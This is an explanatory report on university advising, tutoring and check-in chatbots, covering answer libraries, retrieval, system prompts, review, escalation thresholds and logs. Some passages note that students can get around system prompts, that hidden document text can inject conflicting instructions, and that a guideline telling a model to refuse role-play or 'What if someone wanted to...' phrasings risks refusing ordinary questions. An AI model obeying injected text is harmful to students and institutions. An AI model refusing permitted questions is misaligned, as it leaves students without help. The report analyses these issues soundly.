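# University chatbots that advise and tutor students: content control and human oversight

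## What student-facing chatbots do and how they are studied

A student-facing chatbot is a program that a university or college provides to answer students' messages, either directly or through a member of staff. American colleges have run them by text message since at least 2016, and many now also run them on websites and inside course software. They answer questions about registration and money, help with coursework, and ask students how they are getting on. Some can send only answers that staff approved beforehand, while others compose each reply with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The replies carry the university's name, so each institution has to decide what the program may say, who checks it and when a person takes over.

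### Four messages in one day

A student at an American university might ask the chatbot on its website when her spring fees are due. The answer is a date that the bursar's office knows and that is the same for nearly everyone. If the chatbot gives the wrong date, she could face a late charge or lose her place in a class. Content control here mostly means that someone keeps the date correct. The office responsible for the accuracy of a set of answers or source pages is called their content owner.

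In the afternoon she asks the same chatbot whether failing statistics will stop her from graduating. This time the answer depends on her major, the rules in force when she entered and whether she may repeat the course. A program without access to her record can give the general rule, which may be wrong for her. She probably needs an advisor, so the most useful thing the software can do is escalate, which means passing a question or a student to a member of staff. Chatbots commonly escalate when the estimated probability of a correct answer falls below a set level, called a confidence threshold. An advising chatbot is a program that handles questions like these two, about courses, requirements, registration, money and campus services.

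A tutoring chatbot helps students with the content of a course, such as a statistics problem. A complete and correct answer can be the wrong reply, since the student may copy it and learn nothing. The instructor therefore has to judge how much help the chatbot should give as well as whether that help is accurate. Ohio State's *The Rise of Chatbots in Higher Education* (2025) also lists uses beyond homework, such as conversation practice in language courses, simulated patients for nursing students and assistants for science labs.

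A check-in chatbot texts students to ask how they are and passes some of their replies to staff. All ten campuses of the University of Hawaiʻi use one. In the autumn of 2025, these chatbots identified 1,905 students who felt nervous or overwhelmed and marked 2,533 for direct follow-up by staff, according to university and supplier figures in Maui Now's *ʻThanks dawg’*. A flag is an automatic mark like this that alerts staff to look at a message or student. A disclosure is a statement to a chatbot about distress, self-harm, harassment, immigration status or another sensitive personal matter. For example, a student might reply to a check-in text at one in the morning that she can't cope. The most important questions then are who will read the flag, how soon, and what she sees on her phone in the meantime. She could also have sent that message to the fee chatbot, since all three types of chatbot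 can receive disclosures, although only check-in chatbots invite them.

### Where the words of a reply come from

An approved-answer library is a stored set of questions and staff-approved answers. When a student sends a message, the program estimates which stored question fits it best and sends the matching answer without composing new text. It can pick the wrong answer or send an outdated one, but it can't make up information, such as a fee. It also can't answer questions that the library doesn't cover.

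A generative chatbot composes each reply with a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage with likely words. It copes much better than older chatbots with slang, half-finished sentences and unexpected questions. However, usually nobody at the university reads the reply before the student does, and the model can state a false deadline as fluently as the true one. The University of Johannesburg launched its chatbot MoUJi in 2019 as a conventional program and has since rebuilt it on a language model. ITWeb reports that the rebuilt version no longer relies on scripted responses or fixed keywords and can converse in isiZulu, Afrikaans, Sesotho or English.

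One way universities control a generative chatbot is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program first finds passages in documents the university has chosen and the language model then writes an answer from them. The university then does much of the work of controlling answers by maintaining web pages instead of writing the answers itself. The University of Pardubice in the Czech Republic has planned a chatbot of this kind for applicants. It will draw only on the university's study portal, which the university will scan regularly for changes. Metro.cz's *Pardubická univerzita spustí AI chatbota, bude odpovídat na otázky o studiu* describes about nine months of preparation, during which the university tested several chatbots and the quality of its own data. Data quality matters because RAG repeats any mistakes in the pages. The search step can also retrieve an outdated page,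 and the model can still add a claim that no passage supports.

A system prompt is a set of standing written instructions that the language model receives before the student's message. For a tutoring chatbot, it might say to ask for the student's own attempt first and to offer a hint before any solution. Staff can rewrite the prompt in minutes. Models usually follow it, but a persistent student can sometimes get around it. The strictest arrangement is pre-delivery review, in which a staff member approves or edits each AI draft before the student sees it. Students then no longer get instant replies, including late at night.

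### Campus tools and general assistants

These methods work best where somebody has configured a tool for one campus and a narrow purpose. Many universities now also license a general assistant for everyone. The University of North Carolina at Greensboro recently opened Spartan AI, a workspace that gives its users access to several models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. According to WHQR's *UNC Greensboro launches Spartan AI* (2026), the information users enter stays within the campus administration and does not train the models, while individual instructors still decide whether students may use the tool for coursework. Stanford gave similar reasons for its campus pilot of three commercial assistants, which runs through August 2027. Stanford University IT's *New AI Tools for Stanford Arrive June 30* cites better data protection and lower prices than groups could get by buying on their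 own.

Both universities have gained control over data and access, but they have much less control over content. The student could send all four of her messages to a general assistant, and no bursar would have checked its answer about fees. Rules on using AI for homework vary by classroom. In California State University's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), a survey with 94,060 responses from students, faculty and staff, about 19 percent of faculty respondents encouraged AI use and 18 percent forbade it entirely.

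How common each kind of tool is depends heavily on the question asked. The most useful figures come from Flaherty and Custer (2026), in *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers*, who surveyed American campus technology chiefs in March and April:

| Technology chiefs reporting that their institution ... | 2026 |
|---|---|
| gives students generative AI through an institution-wide license | 61% (27% in 2025) |
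| gives students generative AI through a custom-built tool | 2% |
| uses virtual assistants or chatbots | 49% |
| uses AI in student advising and support | 19% |
| uses AI in tutoring | 16% |

Only 130 of the 2,379 people invited to take the survey replied. The stated margin of error of 8 percentage points covers only chance, not differences between those who replied and those who didn't. Still, the increase in campus-wide licenses is too large to be due to chance. The chatbot item is harder to interpret because it does not separate tools for students from tools for staff. The survey has no item on check-in chatbots.

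Other counts are higher. Comm100's *AI-Backed Service Takes Hold in Higher Ed*, a survey report from a company that sells chat software, found that three in four institutions have AI-backed student services or are rolling them out. Chan (2026), in *How Colleges and Universities are Adopting AI in Higher Education*, coded the websites of the world's 100 top-ranked universities and found AI-powered campus services at 93 percent of them. However, these universities are unusually rich, and one with only a chatbot for computer problems would have counted. About half is a safer estimate of the share of ordinary American colleges that have a chatbot of any kind.

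### From Pounce to campus-wide assistants

The best-known early case is Pounce, which Georgia State University introduced in 2016 to reduce "summer melt", the loss of students who commit to a college but never arrive. *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road* (Page and Gehlbach, 2017) describes earlier attempts to reduce it, which relied on individual outreach by counselors or on automated text messages. The start-up AdmitHub built Pounce, which texted admitted students about required tasks and approaching deadlines, according to Brookings' *Freezing summer melt in its tracks*, and also answered their questions.

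The university gave Pounce to half of its admitted students who had an American mobile number. Over four months, Pounce exchanged nearly 200,000 messages with 3,100 students, according to eCampus News (2017), or roughly 64 per student. Page and Gehlbach found that students assigned to it were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enroll on time. The university then extended it to all incoming freshmen, Supiano reported in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*. Wayne State University in Detroit began using an AdmitHub chatbot in April 2018, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Using AI to Help Students Learn "How to College"*. Shortly before AdmitHub renamed itself Mainstay, it was working with more than a hundred universities, according to Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Navigate the New Challenges of College and Career*.

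ChatGPT's release in late 2022 introduced a different kind of product. By June 2024, universities could choose among ready-made assistants from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. LSE's *Universities need more than off the shelf AI solutions* (2024) found the possibility of universities building their own more intriguing, though few seem to have done so, judging by the 2 percent figure above. Anthropic followed with Claude for Education in April 2025, and *Global Higher Education LLM Landscape* (2026) names Northeastern University, Champlain College and the London School of Economics as its first adopters. OpenAI now claims that hundreds of universities use its education product. Policy has moved more slowly. Higher Ed Dive notes that many colleges are still writing rules for AI use or have yet to start.

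Narrow advising tools have not disappeared. In August 2026 the University of Nevada, Reno announced Ask Wolfie, a virtual guide for commonly asked questions.

### Why colleges buy them, and who is involved

University of Nevada, Reno's *University Student Services unveils new AI virtual guide* (2026) gives the usual reason for introducing such a tool, which is to leave staff more time for relationships with students. Advisors are short of time. *Caseload alignment for holistic advising and student success*, from the student affairs association NASPA, reports averages of 175 to 300 students per advisor at the institutions NASPA works with. An advisor with 300 students needs 75 hours, nearly two working weeks, to give each of them 15 minutes. In an annual survey by the consultancy Tyton Partners, advisors have named high caseloads as the main barrier to better advising every year since 2021.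 The latest edition, introduced in Tyton Partners' *Career Readiness and Financial Pressures at the Forefront of Student Support* (2025), drew on more than 3,000 people at over 825 American institutions.

The other argument for chatbots is that they can answer students outside office hours. Druid (2026), a supplier, found that 39 percent of demand over 15 months came outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. That share is substantial, but most demand still came when staff could be available to take over.

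The company CollegeVine supplies AJ, Rider University's chatbot. The university's marketing and communications office largely runs it from day to day, and the office's senior executive director meets weekly with CollegeVine. The dean of students helped identify the staff whose knowledge went into AJ, which also draws facts from the university's website. When AJ can't answer a question, it sends the student's details to a relevant member of staff, who may be an advisor. Rattigan's *Meet AJ, Rider's new AI chatbot* also reports that one student praised the chatbot's convenience and another wanted AI off the campus altogether.

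With this division of labor, the people best placed to notice a wrong answer often can't change it. Rider's managers expect performance figures about every six weeks and say they will correct bad information, but the correction could come too late for a student who acts on a wrong deadline in the first week. Pardubice's managers have asked who is liable for a wrong answer and intend to settle the question in the supplier's contract.

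### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppliers' counts are easy to misread. Campus Technology's *From Calls to Clicks* (2026), a supplier's white paper on the University of Houston's assistant Shasta, reports more than 9,000 conversations in the first semester, an 82 percent "resolution rate" and a 28 percent drop in calls about financial aid. Druid reports that 99.5 percent of interactions ended without escalation. That figure would include students who left satisfied with a wrong date and, presumably, students who gave up. The drop in calls is closer to a real outcome, but call volumes also change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Officials in Hawaiʻi say the check-in chatbots answered 4,294 questions and saved staff about 357 hours. That is almost exactly five minutes a question, which looks more like a standard allowance than a measured saving.

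Second-hand summaries need the same care. Ohio State cites a 2021 review for the claim that course-specific chatbots are more accurate than general tools like ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was released in 2022, so the review cannot have covered it.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional rules and system designs | Policies, contracts, technical descriptions | What a university intends and who is responsible | Whether staff and software act accordingly |
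| Usage logs | Counts of messages, escalations and flags | What students ask, when, and how often staff step in | Whether answers were correct or helped anyone |
| Outside tests | Testers put questions to chatbots in service and check the replies | Errors that a real student could meet | How many students meet them, and with what result |
| Studies with advisors | Advisors rate or edit AI answers | Whether experts accept the answers and what they change | What students do with them, or how well busy staff review |
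| Randomized trials | Chance decides which students get the chatbot | Its effect on enrollment, grades or other outcomes | Whether the effect holds at other colleges or with newer tools |
| Tutoring experiments | Students work with different limits on the help they get | How those limits affect practice and later tests | Learning over years, or use outside the experiment |
| Research on disclosures | Researchers study what students reveal and how chatbots reply | Whether replies are safe and point to help | Whether a student in crisis gets that help in time |
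| Law | Statutes, regulations, court decisions | What universities and suppliers must do | Whether they comply, or whether students are safer |

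## How universities control what a chatbot says

Three weeks into the term, a student asks her university's chatbot, "Can I still drop chemistry and get my money back?" A good answer gives the last day to drop the course and the share of the fee she would get back. It probably also warns her that dropping below full-time study can affect financial aid. The main ways the university can control the reply are to write it in advance, choose the pages it draws on, give the model instructions, and check the text before she sees it. Many universities combine several of these.

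### Writing the answer in advance

With an approved-answer library, people write the chatbot's replies before students ask their questions. The university can guarantee the wording, because every student whose message matches a given entry reads the same text, but it can't guarantee that the entry fits the question. For example, a message about dropping one course might match an entry about withdrawing from the university, which may have different refund rules.

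Someone outside the university may have approved a chatbot's answer. Ocelot, a company that sells chatbots to colleges, supplies a large set of ready-made answers that already include the college's terms and links. According to *Reviewing and Updating the Ocelot Chat Bot Knowledge Base*, a guide for college staff last modified in 2023, the chatbot uses these answers until the college writes its own. Ocelot's specialists review each new question within two business days, and an edit to a ready-made answer goes live in about 15 minutes. Staff can also set an optional review date, and the system emails them 30 days before it. Without a review date, an outdated answer, such as one giving last year's refund deadline, can stay in the library until someone notices it.

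The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) lets each school or office build its own library of answers for the university's chatbot, AskBlaze. Under UAB's agreement with these units, the chatbot searches the unit's own answers first and then, if none fits, those of other units. This widens coverage, but a student could receive an answer meant for employees. UAB therefore asks writers to name the intended audience wherever it might be unclear.

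### CSUNny and its owners

California State University, Northridge (CSUN) has used a library of this kind since 2018 for CSUNny, its text-message chatbot. *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) describes how it works. Russell is on CSUN's staff. CSUN and its supplier, Mainstay, wrote the questions and answers together. The matching software can't generate text, so when no stored answer reaches the confidence threshold, a staff member replies, and the new question and answer go into the library.

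The library grows this way, but someone has to rewrite answers meant for one student so that they apply to everyone. For example, a staff member might tell a student that she can still drop chemistry because her lab section started late. That reply is right for her but would mislead the next student if it went into the library unchanged.

CSUN also lets only a small team send texts through CSUNny, whereas anyone at the university who has students' email addresses can email them. The Office of the Registrar houses the chatbot and, during the study, oversaw it jointly with the Office of Undergraduate Studies. A communications specialist in the registrar's office wrote all the outgoing messages, an average of 78 campaigns a year, to keep CSUNny's voice consistent. The team deliberately kept the tone upbeat and avoided any suggestion of negative consequences. This restricts content as well as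 tone, and a reminder about a fee deadline is less useful if it leaves out what happens to students who miss it.

Even with one office in charge, data remained scattered across offices. The registrar's office needed a list from the financial aid office before it could remind only the students who hadn't applied for aid. Messages to selected groups fell from about 36 percent of campaigns in 2018–19 to 6 percent in 2022–23. Mata and colleagues suggest that gathering such lists was hard to keep up, although the pandemic also gave CSUN more to tell all its students.

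They say they prefer the library to generative AI because a generative chatbot can make up information and can't reliably protect personal data. CSUN hired Mainstay four years before ChatGPT appeared, so these reasons probably explain why it kept the design more than why it first chose it. Invented information is a serious risk when students ask about money. The point about personal data is weaker, because students' texts pass through a supplier's platform in either case.

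CSUN's approach covers fewer questions. A student might ask whether she would get a refund if she dropped the chemistry lecture but kept the lab, and whether her grant would change. Probably no one has written an entry for that combination, and the program can't join two stored answers into a new one. It will either answer only part of her question or leave her waiting for a person.

### Choosing the pages

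A generative chatbot with retrieval is better suited to a question that involves several policies, because it can combine the academic calendar, the refund policy and the financial aid rules in one reply. The university can guarantee which pages the program searches, but it can't guarantee that the search will find the right passage or that the reply will state it correctly.

California State University, Chico, has published an unusually full description of how it supplies content to CatBot, which answers questions about campus technology. Once a week, a program collects every help article that people can read without signing in and splits each one at its headings. The passages reach the live chatbot within a few hours. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes replies from the passages that best fit a question. The program can't read images, only the text descriptions that authors attach to them,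 and authors can mark material for it to skip.

If a bursar's office used the same system, the chatbot would miss a refund schedule posted as a picture. It might also find the general refund rule and miss an exception under a separate heading. A corrected date could take a week to reach students, compared with 15 minutes for an edit in Ocelot's library.

In a system like CatBot, publishing an article also approves it for the chatbot. The University of Waterloo in Canada separates the two decisions. The rules in its *AI System Deployment* require a project to get permission from an information steward before using any university data, even data that is already public. Waterloo's stated concerns are copyright, licensing and disclosure, so a steward could still approve a page with the wrong date on it.

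Pages that contradict each other cause more trouble. The bursar's page might give September 20 as the last day for a refund while an old orientation handbook gives September 15. *Build it well*, a guide for departments from the University of Notre Dame's AI staff, warns that a chatbot can't settle such a conflict and will confidently pick one version. It advises removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before loading anything. For deadlines and tuition figures, a department should date the text, link to the authoritative page or leave the figure out.

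Jisc, a British organization that supports technology in colleges and universities, is less strict about preparing documents first. Its *Implementing chatbots in Colleges and Universities* (2025) draws on a pilot of a generative chatbot called LearnWise at 12 institutions. The paper presents it as an advantage that they could start without fully cleaning up their documents and let students' questions reveal the gaps. While testing before launch, one institution found that its chatbot was using outdated terms for its policies. Staff traced the fault to old documents and corrected those too. That they found it before launch supports Notre Dame's approach, and Jisc also tells institutions in its own checklist to update key documents first.

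The University of Notre Dame's *Choose your approach* lists the need for exact answers, for legal or financial reasons, among the signs that a chatbot is the wrong tool. A question about a refund amount seems to fit that description. A cautious chatbot would explain how refunds work and link to the official schedule for the amount.

### Instructing the model

Western University's *AI Chatbot Guidelines* (2026) took effect on March 18, 2026. The AI Resource Centre at the university, which is in Canada, is responsible for them. The guidelines address the model as "you", as a system prompt does, and cover topics from tone to emergencies.

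Several of the rules apply to the student's question. The model must be open about being an AI. If it lacks reliable information about refunds, it must say so rather than guess, and suggest an office that can help. It can't make official decisions about grades, admissions or money, or guarantee that policy information is accurate. It should remind her to confirm any dates. A model that followed these rules would give her a cautious outline of university policy and refer her to the registrar.

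The University of Iowa goes beyond disclosure and tells its units not to give a chatbot a persona. A greeting should introduce "your HR virtual assistant" instead of a character called Chatbot Charles. By contrast, CSUN wanted its chatbot, CSUNny, to be a friendly embodiment of the administration.

Western also lists contacts for eleven topics, including financial aid, course enrolment, accessibility and privacy. For privacy and legal questions, it names the office but gives no address. The standard sentence for referring someone to a person gives only the email address of the AI Resource Centre. That office presumably can't decide a refund, so a model that used the sentence for a refund question would send the student to the wrong place, even though the list has better contacts.

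If she asked about chemistry itself, the rules on academic integrity would apply. The model may explain concepts and ways of approaching a problem, but it may not write assignments, directly answer quiz or exam questions, or complete homework without teaching the ideas behind it. These rules are hard to apply because the model usually can't distinguish a question on a live quiz from one on last year's practice sheet.

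Western expects some users to try to get around the rules through role-play, claims of authority or hypothetical questions. It instructs the model to decline politely, without acknowledging the attempt or explaining its restrictions in useful detail. The warning signs include questions that begin "What if someone wanted to...", so a model that applied the rule too literally would refuse to answer an ordinary question such as "What if someone wanted to drop a course after the deadline?" Separate rules cover distress and harassment.

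Instructions like these make some replies much more likely without ruling out others. The model receives the system prompt, any retrieved passages and the student's message as one long text and generates a continuation. Developers train models to give instructions a lot of weight, so a model told to identify itself as an AI will nearly always do so. But no separate mechanism enforces the prompt. "Never guess" is especially hard to follow, because the model would have to detect when it is guessing. A student's message, or text hidden in a document, can also contain instructions that conflict with the university's.

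Universities can control a chatbot more firmly by limiting the data it can reach. According to the University of Notre Dame's *FAQ and glossary*, chatbots that departments build with the university's toolkit have no connection to student records. Users therefore cannot get these chatbots to reveal grades from those records, however they word the request.

A small trial in England shows how instructions can fail to fully control a chatbot. Staff at the Bristol Institute for Learning and Teaching (BILT) took less than 15 minutes to build a chatbot that answered questions about one piece of coursework. BILT's *Evaluating our AI agent* reports that it generally handled simple questions but sometimes misstated its source documents or went beyond them. It also gave much more academic guidance in response to one question about the subject of a poster than to others, which would be unfair to students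 who worded their questions differently. The team concluded that the chatbot was unsuitable for students, but thought that more work on the instructions could probably fix most of the faults. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about chatbots developed with more care.

The chatbot's behavior also changed over several weeks. BILT's *Getting to know the bot* tentatively attributes this to updates to the model and to Copilot Studio, the Microsoft platform the chatbot ran on. A prompt that passes its tests may therefore produce different replies a month later, even if nobody at the university has changed it.

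That makes regular review important, but Western's record of it is unclear. The guidelines list the next review as March 25, 2026, only a week after they took effect, and a copy from June 2026 still shows that date. The year may be a typo for 2027, or Western may have done the review without updating the page. Readers in June could not tell whether the guidelines were current.

### Checking the reply before it goes out

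A university can also have a second program check the chatbot's draft reply and block it if, say, it gives a refund date that doesn't appear in the retrieved passage. This can catch a date that the model invented, but not one that it copied correctly from an outdated page. If the second program is also a language model, it will sometimes miss errors or block good replies.

In *AI should support student services, not impersonate them* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Australian academics Michael Cowling and Joseph Crawford argue that universities should limit what a support chatbot can "do, say and imply". The implications of a reply are the hardest of these to check. For example, "You can drop chemistry until September 20" may be true and still leave a student thinking that dropping it won't affect her financial aid.

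An experienced advisor who reviewed the answer before the student saw it would probably notice the missing warning. This pre-delivery review offers the most protection of the four methods if the reviewer knows the rules and reads carefully, but it takes staff time and delays the answer. BILT suggests a similar method, in which staff ask the chatbot the question themselves and check its answer before passing it on. A former head of admissions at Durham University said that staff had started using the admissions chatbot, Holly, to find answers to their own questions.

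The universities compared below rely mainly on testing before launch and on reviews afterwards. None of them requires a check on every generated reply.

### Who approves a chatbot and who can withdraw it

Before a unit at Queen's University in Ontario launches a public-facing chatbot, whether built or bought, it needs approval from University Relations, the office responsible for communications and brand. The unit runs test questions from a bank kept by the university and submits the replies, and University Relations decides what needs fixing. The questions change, so a unit can't simply prepare its chatbot for a known test. The review covers accuracy, tone, accessibility and risk to the university's reputation, but communications staff may not know whether a refund date, for example, is right. The rules don't cover AI used mainly for teaching, so a tutoring chatbot would come under other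 policies, if any.

Notre Dame has no approval process for building a chatbot. Its only rule is that a department needs permission to use restricted information or another unit's data. The University of Notre Dame's *Chatbots* says departments can make a simple chatbot in an afternoon for people with a university Google account, or work with the central AI team on one for the public. Students presumably have such accounts, so an instructor could give a class a chatbot that nobody else has looked at. The central team deploys public chatbots, but the University of Notre Dame's *Working with AI Enablement* leaves judging their answers to the department.

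The University of Notre Dame's *Test launch and maintain* recommends 50 to 100 test questions for a public chatbot. At least 15 to 20 percent should be difficult cases, such as abusive messages or requests for someone's records. Testers rate each reply as correct, thin, wrong or harmful, and a single harmful reply blocks the launch. The department must set its pass mark before seeing any results. These are sensible rules, but 100 questions is a small sample. Even if the questions were a random selection of what students ask and none drew a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be about 3 percent.

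Notre Dame's testers know the subject but may be eager to launch their own project. Queen's uses outside testers, who know less about refunds. A university could combine the two approaches by having an outside office choose the questions and the content owner mark the replies. Arizona State University has instead planned an automated test, its "Ethical AI Engine", which checks for bias, among other things. It has said that chatbots on its own platforms will have to pass this test before deployment.

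After launch, the work falls mostly on the content owner. The University of Iowa estimates that a chatbot needs five to fifteen hours of monitoring and updating a week. UAB requires two people, one to create answers and another to moderate them. The University of Oxford's *University chatbot governance* calls for user testing and periodic reviews, but does not name anyone who must approve a chatbot or own its content.

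Universities also need a record of changes. If a wrong answer causes a student to miss a refund in September, a page corrected in October won't show what she read. UW-Green Bay's *Copilot Studio (Power Platform)* sends errors through the university's ticketing system, which should leave a trail of what staff changed and when. At Grand Rapids Community College in Michigan, *Add/Update/Remove Knowledge to Chatbot* requires a designated approver to agree to each change to the chatbot's answers. The University of Iowa wants chatbots to record their conversations for later review, which comes closest to showing what a student saw.

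| University | Approval before launch | Named owner | Record of changes or replies | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's University | University Relations, for public-facing chatbots | No specific role | Test results go to University Relations | No published rule; detailed guidance is still in preparation |
| University of Notre Dame | None for building; any harmful test reply blocks launch | Content owner, sponsor and four other roles | Workbook of test failures and their causes | Published list of reasons to retire a chatbot |
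| UAB | Dean or vice president | Content creator and a separate moderator | No published rule | No published rule |
| UW-Green Bay | Follows testing by subject experts | Subject experts | Tickets | No published rule |

Only the University of Notre Dame gives much guidance on withdrawing a chatbot. It tells departments to retire one when nobody owns the content, reviews have stopped or a quality problem can't be fixed. A chatbot keeps replying after its content goes out of date, so students may see no sign of a problem. The central team can disable a chatbot that breaks the university's policy on responsible use, but it doesn't monitor chatbots, so somebody has to report the violation. A chatbot also stops working, and shows users an error message, if it reaches the spending cap its department set. This is most likely in a busy period such as registration, so the university advises departments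 to base the cap on their busiest month.

### Contested subjects

Western wants its chatbots to respond to political topics with balanced, factual information, acknowledge that reasonable people may disagree, and avoid partisan statements. For controversies on campus, the chatbots should direct users to official communications. For example, if a teaching assistants' strike stopped the chemistry labs, a student's question about dropping the course would touch on a dispute that involves the university itself.

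This is reasonable because a careless sentence about who is to blame could be mistaken for the administration's position. The model may also have no information about that morning's negotiations, and it might give two students different answers. An official page that staff update every day is a much better source on whether the labs will run.

The objection is that the policy withholds information students need. A student who asks about a national election would get several points of view, while one who asks about a strike at her university would get a link to official communications, which give the university's side. She may also have a factual question, such as whether the strike has moved the refund deadline, and a model that treats every question related to the strike as controversial could send her to a statement that doesn't mention refunds. The same could happen with questions about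 visa rules, which are politically disputed but which some students urgently need to understand. Western's guidelines cite no evidence on how often a referral leaves a student without an answer, so the arguments for and against the policy both rest on judgment.

Sacramento State's *AI Privacy & Security* requires chatbots to disclose that they are not official. A student who knows this is less likely to mistake a reply for a statement by the administration. The notice doesn't make replies more accurate, though, and BILT argues that a university tacitly accepts responsibility for accuracy when it offers students its own chatbot.

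When staff can see a dispute coming, an approved answer would probably serve students better than a general instruction to the model. The answer could state which labs are canceled and whether the refund deadline has changed, and link to statements from both the university and the union. UAB already tells units to involve subject experts in answers on critical topics such as legal risk. But an office that judges chatbots partly by their effect on the university's reputation may be reluctant to approve a link to the union's statement.

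## When a conversation is passed to staff, and what the logs show

A conversation goes to staff when the chatbot's confidence in its answer is low, when the student asks for a person, or when the student's reply to a check-in is flagged. The route affects who hears about the problem, how long the student waits, and whether she knows that anyone has been told.

### When the program is unsure

Suppose a student texts, "will my grant get cut if i only drop the lab". According to Mainstay's *Knowledge Base*, she gets a standard fallback reply if no stored question scores above the matching threshold. If her message is longer than 120 characters, the fallback suggests sending a shorter one. Mainstay also treats a long message as a sign that she may need help from a person, and recommends that the fallback mention the keyword "#followup".

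A fallback reply does not by itself alert anyone. According to Mainstay's *Email Forwarding & Escalations*, the college can set a rule that emails staff whenever a fallback goes out. Without that rule, someone has to notice the message and forward it by hand. Mata and colleagues describe how CSUN's system flags unanswered questions for an administrator, who can pass them to the right office. Illinois State University's *Mainstay (formerly AdmitHub)* tells students that unanswered questions go to the Technology Support Center, which would presumably have to forward a question about grants to another office.

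Mainstay's instructions set no deadline for the human reply. The email to staff can include a reply drafted by AI. Staff may edit the draft before sending it, which is a form of pre-delivery review. If the email goes to a group address, Mainstay can't notify the other members when one of them has answered, so the student might get two answers, or none if everyone assumes that a colleague has replied.

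### How sure the program should be

A university can work out where to set the threshold by comparing costs. Let p be the chance that the program's answer is correct, L the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a referral, including staff time and the student's wait. If the program answers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it refers the question, the cost is R. The program should therefore answer only when

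(1 − p) × L ≤ R, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − R/L.

Suppose a referral costs $5. A wrong answer about the gym's opening hours might cost a student $10 in wasted time, so the program should answer if it has at least a 0.5 chance of being right. A wrong date for a financial aid application might cost her a $2,000 grant. The threshold then rises to 1 − 5/2,000, or 0.9975, which allows at most one wrong answer in 400.

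A single threshold for every subject works badly. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would needlessly refer many gym questions to staff, while some of its answers about aid would carry an expected cost of $200. Colleges can get closer to the rule by treating subjects separately. Mainstay's customers can have the system alert staff to every message on a chosen topic, and CollegeVine lets universities bar its chatbot from subjects such as the details of financial aid.

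The most important assumption is that p is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a p of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. If p is 0.9975 but the program is right only 98 percent of the time, each answer about the grant has an expected cost of $40, eight times the cost of a referral. A matching score may not be a probability of being right. A message can match a stored question perfectly even though the stored answer gives last year's deadline. Scores can also change meaning when a supplier changes its software, as Mainstay did in July 2024 when it moved its matching to a newer GPT model. A threshold of 0.9975 is also hard to check, because staff would have to mark thousands of answers to distinguish an error rate of one in 400 from two in 400.

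The rule also assumes that staff always answer correctly. If they are right with probability s, the threshold falls to s − R/L. If staff are right 98 percent of the time, a referral no longer guarantees a correct date, so the program should answer the aid question at 0.9775 or above.

R isn't fixed either. On the night before the aid deadline, a student who is referred to staff might have a 10 percent chance of missing it while she waits. That adds $200 to the cost of the referral and lowers the threshold to about 0.9. It would be better for the chatbot to link to the official deadline and refer her question at the same time, but the simple rule doesn't include that option.

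The university pays for most of the staff time, but the student loses the grant. A university that considered only its own budget would therefore set the threshold far too low.

### When the student asks for a person

San Francisco State University introduced its text-message chatbot, Alli Chat, on January 31, 2024. When the chatbot can't answer confidently, a student can reply "#help". Golden Gate Xpress reported that the system then emails a monitor, who starts a conversation with the student. About a dozen staff also watch for questions the chatbot can't answer.

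This arrangement offers help mainly to students whose questions the program has already failed to answer. CollegeVine's *What is the criteria for an email to be escalated* describes an alternative for email. After each reply, the chatbot asks, "Did this help?", and if a student chooses "Need more help", her conversation goes to a contact the university has named. This lets her reject an answer even if the program assigned it high confidence. It won't help her if she believes a wrong date, because she will probably say that the answer helped.

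By default, CollegeVine's chatbot doesn't tell a student that it has escalated her conversation to staff, even if she asked for a person. It keeps replying and doesn't promise that anyone will contact her. A university can add a rule that makes the chatbot tell her. The university can also schedule a follow-up message, typically after 24 to 72 hours, that asks whether she got the help she needed but doesn't mention the escalation. The chatbot cancels this message if she writes again first.

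A student who asks for a person and gets another automatic message may reasonably conclude that the chatbot ignored her, and she can't tell whether to wait or phone the office. A message saying that her question has gone to the financial aid office, with its opening hours, would avoid both problems without promising a reply that staff might never send.

### When a reply to a check-in raises a flag

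A student's reply to a check-in can trigger a flag even if the student hasn't asked for anything. EdSights, which supplies the University of Hawaiʻi's chatbots, sorts replies by urgency. Campus ID News reports that some students need a later follow-up, while certain words and phrases call for immediate intervention.

*Eastern Washington University*, a case study by the chatbot supplier EdSights, describes how staff handle less urgent cases. The university's chatbot, Swoop, texts students every week about their studies, money and wellbeing, and staff review a report on students who need follow-up. Each student's concern becomes an alert in Navigate360, the software the university already used to track students in difficulty, where staff record their actions and the outcome. For example, the financial aid team can contact a student who says she can't pay her fees. The case study doesn't report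 how long students wait to be contacted.

Suppliers promise to alert staff quickly to urgent messages, but they don't promise a quick response from staff. Mainstay's *40% of students don't get assistance for their mental health issues* (2019) says that a text such as "I feel depressed" reaches staff in less than five seconds. At the same time, the student gets an automatic reply with phone numbers for counseling and crisis services. However, an alert sent at one in the morning could go unread for hours.

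CollegeVine's *Mental health and safety escalations* describes a system that emails staff but never transfers a call. Each university decides who watches the inbox after hours. The email includes the student's name, contact details and a summary of the concern. The student is given contact details for a human service but isn't told about the alert, and the university can't change that in these cases. CollegeVine says that not telling students stops them from triggering alerts for attention and from worrying about whether their message reached anyone. The second reason is weak, because a student who has heard nothing has more cause to worry.

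Silence also leaves her unaware that staff have read what she wrote, unless the university warned her beforehand. *Mission AI Chatbot*, a Northern Illinois University page for students, says that replies are confidential but not anonymous and that staff can view them. It also advises students not to share sensitive information, which is awkward because the chatbot asks them how they are coping.

CollegeVine describes a missed escalation as a critical failure and an unnecessary one as taking a few minutes of staff time. Under the threshold rule, L is enormous and R is small, so the chatbot should alert staff even when an emergency seems unlikely. This is the right policy for possible emergencies, regardless of how well the software detects them. But R stays small only while alerts are few, because staff who receive 50 unnecessary alerts a day may read the next one less carefully.

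### What the escalation counts show

Published logs differ in what they count, so their escalation rates are hard to compare:

| Chatbot and period | Volume | Passed to staff | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State, summer 2016 | More than 50,000 student messages | Under 1% | How much the supplier's own staff handled |
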